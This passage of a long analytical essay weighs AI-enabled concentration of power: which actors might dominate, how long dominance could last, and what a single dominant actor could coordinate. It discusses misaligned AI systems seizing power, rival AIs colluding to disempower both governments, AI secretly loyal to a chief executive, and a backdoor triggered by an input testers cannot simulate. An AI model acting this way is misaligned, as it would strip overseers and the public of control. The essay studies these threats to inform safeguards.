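The averages $D_i$ hide a second problem, which is that the people who win great power differ from those who merely could have won it. Suppose ten people are in a position to take over a country. Nine of them would run a world worth 60, and the tenth would run one worth 10, so the average candidate is worth 55. But decent people seldom try to take over countries. If the tenth person is nine times as likely to succeed as each of the others, that person wins half the time, and the average winner is worth only 35. The general rule is

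$$\text{average winner}=\bar v+\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,v)}{\bar w}$$

where $v$ is the value of a candidate's world, $w$ is the candidate's chance of winning, and the bars mark averages over all candidates. When worse candidates have better odds, the covariance is negative. In the example it takes off 20 points. A contest that rewarded honesty or good judgement would add points instead.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses rulers' dependence on other people. This dependence has also helped to keep some candidates out of power. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and 80,000 Hours argues that organisers of such large projects must convince their workers that the work is at least acceptable. A workforce of obedient AI systems would remove that requirement. People whom almost nobody would willingly follow could then compete for power,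 though many terrible rulers have also persuaded people to work for them.

Competition can also favour less cautious actors. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose influence to AI without anyone plotting to take it. They expect decision-makers at every level to face pressure to replace humans with machines, and they expect those who resist to be replaced by those who don't. A race for dominance would put similar pressure on a minister or laboratory director who wanted to stop and check that a system was safe. Even an attempt to dominate through peaceful economic growth would favour leaders who valued dominance above the prosperity that freer trade would bring.

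Political scientists have described regimes in which nobody can remove the winner. Ekiert and Dasanaike (2024) distinguish democratic backsliding, which voters may still halt at an election, from "dictatorial drift", in which a weakly constrained leader gains too much power for any legal procedure to undo. Atherton's *Archetypes of Autocracy* distinguishes autocrats who must accommodate the heads of powerful institutions from those who outmanoeuvre them and rule alone, though the two can look the same from abroad. Neither work measures whether the winners of these struggles are worse people than the losers, so we can only guess at the size of the covariance. A separate worry is that power may change people once they have it.

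### An estimate of the routes to control

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), an essay in Forethought's newsletter, estimates the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent. Most of that risk involves heads of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and an elected leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader account for about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total.

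The percentages combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs were also gut estimates, about narrower questions. Such a model can make someone's opinions consistent without adding any evidence for them. The ranges are wide, and the ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the percentages.

The estimate also assumes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there were a 50 per cent chance that both conditions held, they would contribute 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk of rule by a tiny group. The second condition rules out an AI system taking power for itself, so we cannot use the figure to judge whether people or AI systems are more likely to dominate.

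The 23 per cent figure excludes some outcomes in which one actor dominates. For example, an alliance of democracies could dominate the world while millions of voters kept a share in its decisions. That outcome falls in the other 77 per cent, along with every outcome in which no single actor dominates.

### Autocrats and elected leaders

A small group that wants to control the future through a state must control that state, and the state must dominate the world. In an autocracy, a small group already controls the state. A democratic leader would first have to escape the checks of courts, legislators and voters, so an autocracy could be the larger danger even if it is less likely to dominate. Suppose an autocracy has a 10 per cent chance of dominating and a democracy has a 40 per cent chance. If the democracy's leader has a one-in-four chance of escaping those checks, each country adds 10 percentage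 points to the risk of rule by a tiny group. If the leader's chance is lower than that, the autocracy accounts for more of the risk than the democracy.

China is the obvious autocracy to consider, and its best open model was only about three months behind the leading public models in December 2026. Guests on a November podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter discussed the possibility that China would pull ahead on Earth once robots and factories could rapidly build more of themselves. They also discussed a large American advantage in space. SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, or by striking launch sites. One guest, Avi Parrack, expected the United States to build the means to dominate space but not use them.

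80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never have coups and that democracies rarely slide all the way to dictatorship, which is some reassurance about elected leaders. But in the past, a plotter needed human accomplices. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could weaken this protection, each favouring a somewhat different group.

| What changes | Who is best placed to exploit it |
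|---|---|
| AI systems that replace soldiers and officials obey one person instead of the law | Heads of state and military leaders |
| AI systems appear to serve the public but secretly serve one person or a small group | Leaders of AI projects |
| Only a few people can use AI that is far better than any human at strategy or persuasion | Senior officials in AI projects and government |

A head of government and a company leader have good reason to work together. The politician has legal authority and command of the army, while the company has the AI and the people who understand it. The partnership also turns the company's biggest obstacle, its own government, into an ally. The 8 per cent for company leaders alone therefore understates their importance, because this partnership is one of the two largest routes to dominance.

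Such a group might not need a coup. In an 80,000 Hours interview, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar imagines voters growing rich from AI and choosing whichever candidate offers them the nicest benefits. In her scenario, a few oligarchs behind the elected government decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Actors who were good at pleasing voters and staying out of sight would then have the advantage.

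Controlling one country would still fall well short of controlling the world. 80,000 Hours stresses that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, not even the most powerful government. Forethought thinks other countries could preserve the balance of power by threatening war, or refusing to supply parts for making chips, unless the leading country gave them access to its AI. But in a companion post, also called *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson and colleagues suggest that somebody who wanted to rule the world might do best to take over the leading AI country first. A coup there would be much more dangerous than one elsewhere.

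### Whether a company could overpower its government

A company acting alone looks like the weaker contender because its government can take it over. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that this safeguard might stop working. She expects people to need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Software developers already use AI to find and repair security flaws before attackers exploit them, and auditors and armies may eventually depend on it as heavily.

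That dependence is easier to tolerate while several companies sell similar systems, because a government can use one supplier's AI to check another's. Cotra points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. But in an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could become a vast difference in ability. Other systems might then be too weak to detect or resist what the leader's AI could do, so that, in Cotra's example, people would have to rely on Claude to protect them from Claude.

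A company in this position could train its AI to secretly obey the chief executive, then sell it for use throughout the government. It could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that could threaten the American military. Both possibilities depend on how fast AI improves, and Cotra presents them as plausible dangers rather than forecasts.

A reader, Linch, replied to Cotra that full or partial nationalisation was much more likely, with the executive branch deciding what goals to give the AI. nonplus's estimate rests on the same objection, since a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Forethought also expects a government to step in, but worries that officials would set up the resulting state project hastily and without foreign partners. If these replies are right, part of the danger shifts from companies to heads of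 government.

The replies also assume that officials will notice in time and want to act. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, gives some reason to doubt both. On 29 September, company executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment that left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to impose sanctions. Görgen also reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed the websites of two American government bodies without the company noticing. A government watching from outside could miss even more. Still, a president who felt threatened could abandon a voluntary pledge long before a company could build an army.

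A company would find it even harder to win through economic growth alone. Starting from less than 1 per cent of world output, it would have to grow about 99-fold relative to the rest of the world to produce more than everyone else combined. That is more than two rises like Britain's in a row, and a government could tax the company, regulate it or seize its data centres at any point along the way. Cotra's case is much stronger if the company gains a sudden lead and hides it than if its lead grows slowly in public view.

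If a company came to dominate, its governance structure would do little to prepare it for that role. Forethought notes that nobody designed corporate boards to govern political power or has tested them at it. A chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it once the AI was obedient enough. Even a board that kept control would answer to the largest shareholders, who are probably a small fraction of society. Company leaders succeed by raising money and building good products quickly, which is little evidence of how they would treat people who could no longer refuse to deal with them.

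Cotra considers keeping several companies evenly matched, but governments would find this hard to arrange, and a tighter race would leave less time to make AI safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would have to check that companies complied. Another reader, Nate Sharpe, asked whether it would be better to avoid building AI that matches human researchers.

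### Alliances and international bodies

An alliance of democracies would be harder to stop than any of its members. It would have more military power and fewer potential enemies. Forethought adds that it could contain the whole supply chain for advanced chips, so outsiders would lose one of their best threats, which is to cut off that supply. But the alliance would first have to form. Today's leading AI companies are in the United States and compete with one another, and the United States would have to share control of its most valuable technology with governments that currently have less of it.

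The alliance's main attraction is the selection pressures on its leaders, who would have to win elections at home and persuade their partners before acting. A ruthless politician might still win one country's election, but to take over the alliance they would also have to defeat or win over several other governments. This protection depends on those governments being independent, so it would disappear if one member supplied all the AI and the rest merely used it.

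An international body open to every country looks much less likely to dominate. The United States would have to give up even more power, and Forethought fears that pressing for global democracy could lead the US to go ahead alone. A wider membership might not select better leaders either. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or the army, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join a shared AGI project. This evidence is indirect, because respondents were judging how their own countries should be governed, not whom they would send to run a world body.

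Leaving countries out also carries risks. A government that expected an alliance to rule it might steal the technology, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. Forethought therefore wants the alliance to promise outsiders large benefits and give them credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. If outsiders didn't believe those assurances, the alliance might provoke a conflict that destroyed it.

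### AI systems

An AI system could also dominate without any person controlling it. The companion post by Davidson and colleagues compares this with a human takeover and finds the two surprisingly similar. In an AI takeover, a superhuman AI that is misaligned (has goals its developers did not intend) seizes power for itself, while in a human takeover it seizes power for a small group that controls it. An AI system might overcome the obstacle that would stop a company, because governments could already have put it in charge of their defences.

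Rivalry between states may not prevent misaligned AI systems from taking control. Cotra considers a world in which one misaligned AI runs the American military and another runs the Chinese military. The two could have different goals and still cooperate to disempower both governments. Using several AI suppliers therefore protects better against an ambitious chief executive than against AI systems that share a reason to end human control.

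Training, rather than elections or boardroom struggles, would select an AI ruler. Cotra warns that training could easily give AI systems incentives to undermine human control, and that developers are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so the same fault could appear in all of them. It is hard to know how bad an AI takeover would be. Davidson has argued that a human takeover might be worse, which is a reason not to assume that an AI system would be the worst actor to dominate.

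The gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is different, because humans could lose their influence to many competing AI systems without any one of them dominating. That possibility counts against the plural order, because anyone comparing a plural order with a dominated world has to average over the plural order's bad versions as well as its good ones.

### How the verdict changes with the mix

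The table is an example with invented values and probabilities. Each of the last three columns shows a different guess about which actor would dominate if one did.

| Dominant actor | Value of its world | Hostile mix | Middling mix | Favourable mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance of democracies | 80 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Democratic government that voters can still remove | 70 | 20% | 30% | 25% |
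| International body | 70 | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Company leader | 30 | 15% | 10% | 5% |
| Autocrat, or elected leader who has escaped all checks | 10 | 40% | 20% | 5% |
| Misaligned AI system | 0 | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| **Average value** | | **30.5** | **53.5** | **71** |

If a plural order is worth 60, a dominated world is much worse under the hostile mix, slightly worse under the middling one and better under the favourable one. If a plural order is worth only 50, a dominated world is better under the middling mix too. People who agree on the value of each actor's world could still disagree about dominance because they expect different winners.

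Changing who is likely to win would raise the average. In the hostile mix, moving 10 percentage points of probability from the autocrat to the alliance adds 7 points. Improving the people who might win would also raise it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends making it more likely that the politicians and chief executives with most power over superintelligence are responsible, competent and accountable. If that raised the value of the world in the autocrat's row from 10 to 30, it would add 8 points to the average. This would be hard to achieve because the people in that row are the best at avoiding accountability.

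The result of this arithmetic depends heavily on the 23 per cent estimate. Suppose rule by fewer than 25 people is worth 10 and rule by any other dominant actor is worth 80. A dominated world is then worth more than 60 on average only if the chance that its dominant actor is a tiny group is less than two-sevenths. If the overall chance of rule by a tiny group is 23 per cent, the total chance that anyone dominates must be above about 80 per cent, with alliances and other broadly based actors making up the remaining 57 points or more. If the chance of rule by a tiny group were 10 per cent, any total above 35 per cent would be enough.

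## Whether dominance would last

How much harm or good a dominant actor could do depends on how long it stayed in power. Suppose an autocrat's world is worth 10 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the plural order that follows is worth 60. If the regime has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, it lasts a century on average, and the expected average over the next thousand years is about 55. If the yearly chance is 0.01 per cent, the regime will probably last the whole thousand years, and the expected average falls to about 12. If the dominant actor were instead an alliance whose world was worth 80, the averages would be about 62 in the first case and 79 in the second.

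### What ended past regimes

In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century could have lasted much longer. Only military defeat removed the Nazis, who faced no serious opposition at home once Hitler was dictator. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even though millions starved under them. Reform came later, when conditions were comparatively good, from leaders who were unwilling to keep making the sacrifices that totalitarian rule required.

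Succession was the weak point. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping moved China towards a market economy. By 1985 the Soviet leadership was running short of reliable veterans of the Stalin years and chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms led to much larger changes. Caplan thinks successors softened partly because senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and so lost faith in their own system. A regime could shut out the world, as North Korea does, but it would then learn little from abroad and fall behind rivals who might one day overthrow it.

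A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without anyone overtaking it. Caplan gave a 5 per cent chance that such a government would form within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if the number fell to one. All three figures are guesses, but the 250-fold difference between the last two shows how much he thought other countries mattered in keeping tyranny temporary.

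In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman go through much of the same history and ask what AGI would change.

| What ended or changed past regimes | Example | What AGI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | Deng's reforms after Mao died | Rulers could live far longer, or hand over to AI systems that do not age |
| Rebellion | Russian soldiers who joined the crowds in 1917 | Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers |
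| Foreign rivals | The Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire | A dominant actor would have no rival able to invade |
| New technology | Farming, which favoured more hierarchical societies | A dominant actor could control new inventions, and eventually few would remain to be made |
| New ideas | Protestantism, which spread with the help of the printing press | The regime's AI systems could stay loyal whatever the public believed |

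Caplan doubts that better surveillance alone would make totalitarian rule last longer, because jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep people in the later Soviet Union afraid. The threat to the regime came from secret sceptics inside the party. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could expose such sceptics, and about life-extension technology that could keep a leader alive. AGI might make the party unnecessary.

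Longer life might extend dictators' rule surprisingly little. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. For example, if death, rebellion, invasion and new technology each had a 1 per cent chance of ending a regime in any year, the regime would have an even chance of lasting 17 years, and abolishing death would raise that only to 23. Stalin and Mao had suppressed most of the other dangers, so old age limited their rule more than it limits a typical dictator's.

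### How small the yearly risk must be

If a regime has the same chance $p$ of ending every year, its chance of surviving for $t$ years and its half-life (the time by which it has an even chance of having ended) are

$$S(t)=(1-p)^t,\qquad t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln 2}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

If dominance has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, its half-life is 69 years. For a half-life of a million years, the yearly chance must be about one in 1.4 million.

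Humanity itself may not meet that standard. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. That is about one in a million per year, which gives a half-life of about 690,000 years. An AI civilisation should be hardier, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun, and computers can run on nuclear power until the dust settles.

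Rulers would not need this level of safety at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which rulers who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty.

Whether this would make their power permanent depends on how fast the risk falls. Suppose they have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in the first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk halves with each new period, they have about an 81 per cent chance of never losing power. If it stays at 10 per cent per period, they are certain to lose power eventually, but they have about a 17 per cent chance of lasting 1.3 million years.

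### Storing values without loss

*AGI and Lock-in* first claims that a powerful and determined group could preserve its values exactly. The paper's argument is about what such a group could do, rather than what anyone probably will do.

Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would have thought of a technology they never imagined. With AGI, founders could leave behind a whole mind, either a digital copy of a person or an AI system that had discussed thousands of hard cases with them. If officials later disagreed about what "preserving democracy" required, they could start up the stored mind and ask it.

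Computers can also correct damage to what they store. The simplest method is to keep several copies and use the version that most of them share. As the number of copies grows, the chance that random damage will reach a majority of them falls exponentially. The same method works for calculations: several machines perform each step and pass on the most common answer. To keep the overall chance of error the same as calculations get longer, the total work must grow in proportion to $w\log w$, where $w$ is the number of steps. A billion-step calculation therefore needs only one and a half times as much duplication per step as a million-step one.

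Keeping the copies in different places would protect them from fires and earthquakes. The founders' values would be destroyed only if somebody attacked all the copies or a catastrophe reached the whole world.

### Keeping AI systems from drifting

Even if an institution's values are stored perfectly, the AI systems running it may not keep acting on them. These systems have to learn about the world, and learning may change their goals. An AI system enforcing a weapons ban might come to treat every traveller as an enemy after decades of chasing smugglers.

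Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would limit the power of AI systems that have been learning for a long time. The institution could frequently reset its AI officials to an earlier, thoroughly tested version. An AI researcher needs a longer memory than frequent resets allow, so less experienced copies could check each of its designs. For the most important decisions, the institution could start up several copies of the original mind and give them the evidence in different orders. If their verdicts depended on the order, it would know something was wrong.

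The institution could also let the copies vote. If each of three copies errs with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of a wrong majority is

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3$$

With $p$ at 1 per cent, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. To connect this with the half-lives, suppose that the institution makes one decision a year that would destroy it if it chose wrongly. The last column adds a flaw that misleads every copy at once in one decision in 10,000.

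| Copies voting | Chance of a wrong majority | Half-life with independent errors | Half-life with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 69 years | 68 years |
| 3 | 0.03% | 2,300 years | 1,700 years |
| 5 | 0.001% | 70,000 years | 6,300 years |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 2 million years | 6,900 years |

Seven independent copies would be enough for a half-life of more than a million years. With the shared flaw, the half-life could not exceed about 6,900 years, however many copies voted. Independence is a reasonable assumption for stray hardware faults, but copies of one AI system will tend to make the same mistakes. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore recommends using voting only to protect against random drift, and only among systems with slightly different backgrounds.

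To find flaws that its AI systems share, the institution would have to test them in simulated crises and examine their internal computations. Simulations could miss some flaws. For example, a system could behave well until it saw the factors of a particular enormous number. The system could easily recognise these factors, but testers could not calculate them and so could not include them in a simulation. To find such a trigger, testers would need to understand the system's inner workings well. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their arguments about storing values and preventing disruption solid. They are less sure that developers could give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting, because they cannot show that they have ruled out every source of drift.

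An institution that feared drift enough could forbid its AI systems to think about certain things. If an argument made them doubt the founding values, simpler systems could recognise it and block it. The institution could go on to halt progress in philosophy, and then in technology. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore makes its most confident claim about stability for millions of years on Earth, which is possible even without further progress. Stability for trillions of years would require space travel and might involve meeting aliens.

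The scheme also assumes that developers learn to make AI systems pursue the goals they intend. A dominant institution would have an easier version of this problem than today's companies do. It would need only human-level systems, and it could use slow and expensive safety methods because it could ban competing systems. If developers never solved the problem, misaligned AI systems would probably rule instead, and their dominance might also last.

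### Stopping people from ending it

An institution with obedient AI systems and no military or economic rivals could, in principle, assign an AI guard to every person. In 2022, renting eight advanced chips, which together had perhaps as much computing power as a human brain, cost $10 an hour. Renting that many for each of eight billion people, day and night, would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be about 7 per cent of 2022 output, and it could be a much smaller share of the output of an economy with AGI.

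The institution probably wouldn't need such complete surveillance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army or leaving to found an independent society in space. They are less sure about hacking attacks, which might spread everywhere at once in a highly centralised world, much as a shared flaw could mislead every copy of an AI judge.

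Goldstein and Salib (2026) object in *Liberalism Forever* that unchallenged dominance and plentiful AGI are strong assumptions. They also think that AI agents may have goals of their own, which would bring them into conflict with the rulers they serve. A ruler might then have to bargain with AI systems as earlier rulers bargained with their generals. This is a good reason to doubt that a human dictator would be secure forever, but a weaker reason to doubt that dominance would last, because the AI systems might win and take the ruler's place.

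### How much this century could settle

*AGI and Lock-in* defines lock-in by a fall in uncertainty, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord defines it as key features of civilisation becoming almost impossible to change. Ord's definition is hard to apply if rulers create successors who have no wish to change anything, because it is unclear whether those successors could do otherwise. The uncertainty definition avoids this difficulty because their behaviour is easy to predict. Its drawback is that it also covers a society that has considered its values carefully and is unlikely to change its mind.

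MacAskill prefers the concept of persistent path-dependence. An event has this kind of effect if it could easily have gone another way, its results last for much of civilisation's future, and those results predictably change how good that future is likely to be. A contest between the United States and China for world leadership could qualify even if the winner's government later changed beyond recognition.

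He expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread. If $V$ is the value of the future and $C$ is everything that happens this century, then

$$\operatorname{Var}(V)=\operatorname{Var}(E[V\mid C])+E[\operatorname{Var}(V\mid C)]$$

The first term is the part that this century settles, and MacAskill estimates that it is a third of the total variance. If the standard deviation (the typical spread) is 30 points today, it would be about 24 by the end of the century. This estimate is a personal judgement and leaves most of the future open, but a third is a large share for one century to settle if civilisation might last for millions of years.

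Several of the mechanisms he describes could work without a dictator. Once people can design new minds, they may give those minds the moral views of the day, which would end whatever moral progress comes from young people rejecting their elders' opinions. People may also learn to edit their own beliefs. A religious zealot could choose to become permanently certain, and friends might feel pressure to prove their loyalty by doing the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that AI could make commitments irrevocable, including treaties that both sides later regret.

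Global concentration of power would make all of these more dangerous. A ruler could design citizens who sincerely supported the regime, and would then not need to watch them. Dictators never have to hear an opposing argument, and MacAskill expects the people who win that much power to be unusually prone to sadism and narcissism. He accepts, though, that a world dictator might think carefully and later give up power.

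### Whether an unchallenged ruler would decay

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson says MacAskill is too quick to infer permanence from immortality. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values change. Software need not die either, but it gets harder to maintain. Hanson also doubts that one AI project could suddenly get far enough ahead to take over the world. Even if one did, he expects its descendants to meet competing alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so their rule would not be eternal, but it could still last for a very long time.

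In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson suggests that a government without competitors might decay from within. He compares it to large software systems, to which programmers keep adding features until the parts become so entangled that replacing the whole program is easier than changing it. He also points to legal systems, which get more complicated in a similar way, and to the rise and fall of empires. He cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, who found that premodern states became more vulnerable as they aged. The half-life formula overestimates how long such states last because it assumes that the yearly risk never rises.

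Restoring an AI system from a tested copy would undo some of this decay, but the restored system would still have to deal with a changing world. The decay Hanson describes is therefore a greater threat to institutions that want to keep growing and inventing than to those content to stagnate. Decay is also more likely to end a regime when a healthier rival can replace it. By Caplan's reasoning, a world government could become poor and badly run and still keep power. Hanson later wrote in *Beware Competent World Govt* that he had missed the most worrying possibility, a well-run world government with bad values.

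In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky treats lock-in as one of the weaker parts of his case that this century could be the most important in history. He thinks technology could greatly reduce most sources of change, including death, natural disasters and rulers' limited control over events. He considers competition between societies the source most likely to survive. It might still end if the first developer of advanced AI gained a lead equivalent to several centuries, if the great powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved much easier to defend than to attack.

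### Whether reflection would lead rulers to the same place

A dominant actor's values would matter less if every possible winner eventually came to the same conclusions. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for this. If there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover, institutions that kept thinking might end up behaving alike even if their founders disagreed. Only institutions that refused to think about some questions could then lock in very different values, and perhaps few people would want to build an institution whose goals they could never revise.

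MacAskill worries that people will avoid moral truths that conflict with what they already want. Goldstein and Salib reply that people can protect a doctrine by withdrawing from others, but it may then die out, and anyone who goes out to preach it risks hearing a better argument. They expect open exchange to favour progress if it tends to reward truth more than catchiness.

The appeal to convergence works best in a world with many independent actors. A sect that shuts itself off from its neighbours may lose trade, recruits and useful ideas to them. A dominant actor could stop listening to others without these losses, because it would have no rivals. Convergence is therefore a weaker reason to accept a dominant actor than it may seem, unless that actor already wanted to have its mind changed.

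### How a plural order could lock itself in

Keeping many actors in power would not by itself keep the future open. *AGI and Lock-in* counts it as lock-in if independent groups of settlers leave Earth in different directions and travel so far that nobody can ever coordinate them again. If a hundred groups left and five kept slaves, the other 95 might agree that slavery must end everywhere but be unable to stop it.

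If defence were much easier than attack, whoever reached a star system first might hold it indefinitely, so the first allocation of territory would be especially important. MacAskill estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light. Auctioning star systems, rather than leaving them to the first to arrive, would favour whoever was rich at the time. Goldstein and Salib argue that trade can undo an early advantage, noting that Standard Oil no longer dominates the oil market. But Standard Oil was also subject to a government that could break it up, and there might be no such authority over whoever held a well-defended star system.

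Rivalry could also settle the future. Karnofsky describes a world in which digital beings (minds that run on computers) compete so fiercely that the hardest-working and most aggressive ones fill the galaxy. Nobody would rule this world, but its character would be predictable because beings who cared about much besides gaining resources would lose out. He contrasts it with "true dynamism", in which important events remain unpredictable, and suggests that people might have to protect that dynamism deliberately.

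Even a few hostile governments could keep one another in power. Caplan discusses the three totalitarian states of George Orwell's novel *1984*, whose endless war helps each keep its people loyal, and none of which has a free neighbour to make it look bad. He thinks such a world would become less stable if it split into more countries, because one of them might liberalise. How long tyranny lasts may therefore depend on both the number of independent powers and whether any of them is free.

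### Stability that protects democracy

Liberal democracy may need some lasting protection to survive. Suppose a free society has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of falling into a tyranny it can never escape. Over a thousand years, its chance of falling is 63 per cent. To stay free for much longer, it would have to make that yearly chance far smaller and keep it small, which is a form of lock-in. MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox.

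AGI could make the need for stability urgent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an enormous amount of political upheaval might happen in a single year, because AI systems could think and invent much faster than people. Leaders might then need much stronger institutions just to live out their lives in safety, and once they had built them, making them last longer might take little extra effort.

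One proposal is to design institutions that resist all sources of change except those people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. AI police could refuse to help with a coup but obey a newly elected government. A constitution could protect elections forever while leaving the tax rate open to change, and could make other commitments explicitly temporary. These institutions would still depend on whoever interpreted the rules. An AI judge that could ignore a coup plotter might also ignore voters who wanted to replace it.

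Hanson fears that any central body strong enough to protect reflection and restrain competition might itself lock in the values of its day. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might prevent a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan replied that a world government would almost certainly begin as a democracy, but he worried that it might not remain one and that by then no free country would be left outside it.

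## What one dominant actor could do that many actors cannot

A world government that might turn into a tyranny, with no free country outside it, would have to offer a great deal to be worth the risk. Bostrom thinks a good one could. He argues that every kind of singleton could solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each does better by going ahead. Fishing fleets emptying a shared sea face this problem. Bostrom lists four such problems that could matter greatly for humanity's future: arms races, a wasteful race to settle space, a technological breakthrough that lets whoever makes it seize an extreme advantage, and evolution towards a world nobody wants.

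One company could prevent overfishing by buying every boat, but the fleets could also prevent it by agreeing on quotas and paying for patrols. The case for a dominant actor therefore depends on whether the benefits require one actor with power over everything or only an enforceable agreement.

### Arms races

Suppose two countries must each decide whether to build a new weapon. The values in the table are invented, with A's score first.

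| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 60, 60 | 20, 70 |
| **A builds** | 70, 20 | 40, 40 |

If B holds back, A scores 70 by building and 60 by holding back. If B builds, A scores 40 by building and 20 by holding back. A therefore builds either way, and so does B. Both end up with 40 when they could have had 60, even if they never go to war.

A dominant actor could forbid the weapon. A treaty could have the same effect if the expected penalty for cheating were high enough. Suppose a country that cheats loses 40 points if inspectors find the weapon. With a 30 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is 12, so building against a rival that holds back is worth 58, less than the 60 from holding back too. But a country that expects its rival to cheat still does better by building (28 rather than 20), so mistrust could restart the race. With a 60 per cent chance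 of discovery, the expected penalty is 24, and holding back is the better choice whatever the rival does.

These sums hold only if somebody will impose the penalty even when both sides have cheated. A dominant actor could do that, but two rivals with nobody above them can only punish each other by resuming the race. That threat can deter a country that would gain 10 points by cheating this year and lose 20 in every later year, but not one that could win outright with a year's head start. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, so that whoever struck first would survive almost unharmed. Fear that the other side would strike first could then have been enough to start a war. AI that could give one side a decisive strategic advantage would create similar pressure.

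The Cold War gives some support to both views. The superpowers had 70,000 nuclear warheads by 1986, and decades of negotiation achieved only limited disarmament, even though scrapping most of the weapons could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between a third and a half, though some scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the danger was always very low. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and partly because of treaties, only nine states have any. Agreements can restrain an arms race without a dominant actor, but these were helped by the difficulty of making bombs and by both superpowers' ability to retaliate after an attack.

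### Cutting safety to keep pace

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and his colleagues calculated that it would not. Bostrom asks what the Manhattan Project would have done if the calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of ending all life, and if another ten years of study could have settled the matter. Its leaders would have wanted the whole world to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. Citing work by Armstrong and colleagues, Bostrom suggests that the leading developer of superintelligence could likewise have to choose between launching an AI that was not yet safe and losing its lead to somebody willing to take greater risks.

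Suppose the leading developer's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and six more months of testing would cut that to 2 per cent. A developer with no rivals could finish the testing first. But if a rival is three months behind with a system that carries a 20 per cent risk, and whoever launches first will stop the other, launching at once can look like the responsible choice. Developers can still accept some delay under competition, as Anthropic did when it put off training its next model by at least six weeks, but a delay long enough to lose the lead would be harder to accept.

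*Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues instead that rivals improve safety. The public has often found faults in released models that the developers' testers missed. A single organisation would probably spend less on looking for faults than many organisations would together, so an AI system might deceive it more easily. Bostrom describes a similar advantage of having many states. If one adopts a ruinous economic system, its people can emigrate, and better-run neighbours can overtake it or show it how to reform.

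Both arguments can be right because they concern different faults. Outsiders are good at finding problems that developers can repair after release, but they cannot help with a fault that first appears as a catastrophe. Common safety rules for several developers would reduce the reward for rushing and keep the outside checks, so this benefit does not require a dominant actor, or even a merger of the West's AGI projects. The rules would still have to cover every developer close enough to the lead to exploit a delay.

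### Seizing an extreme advantage

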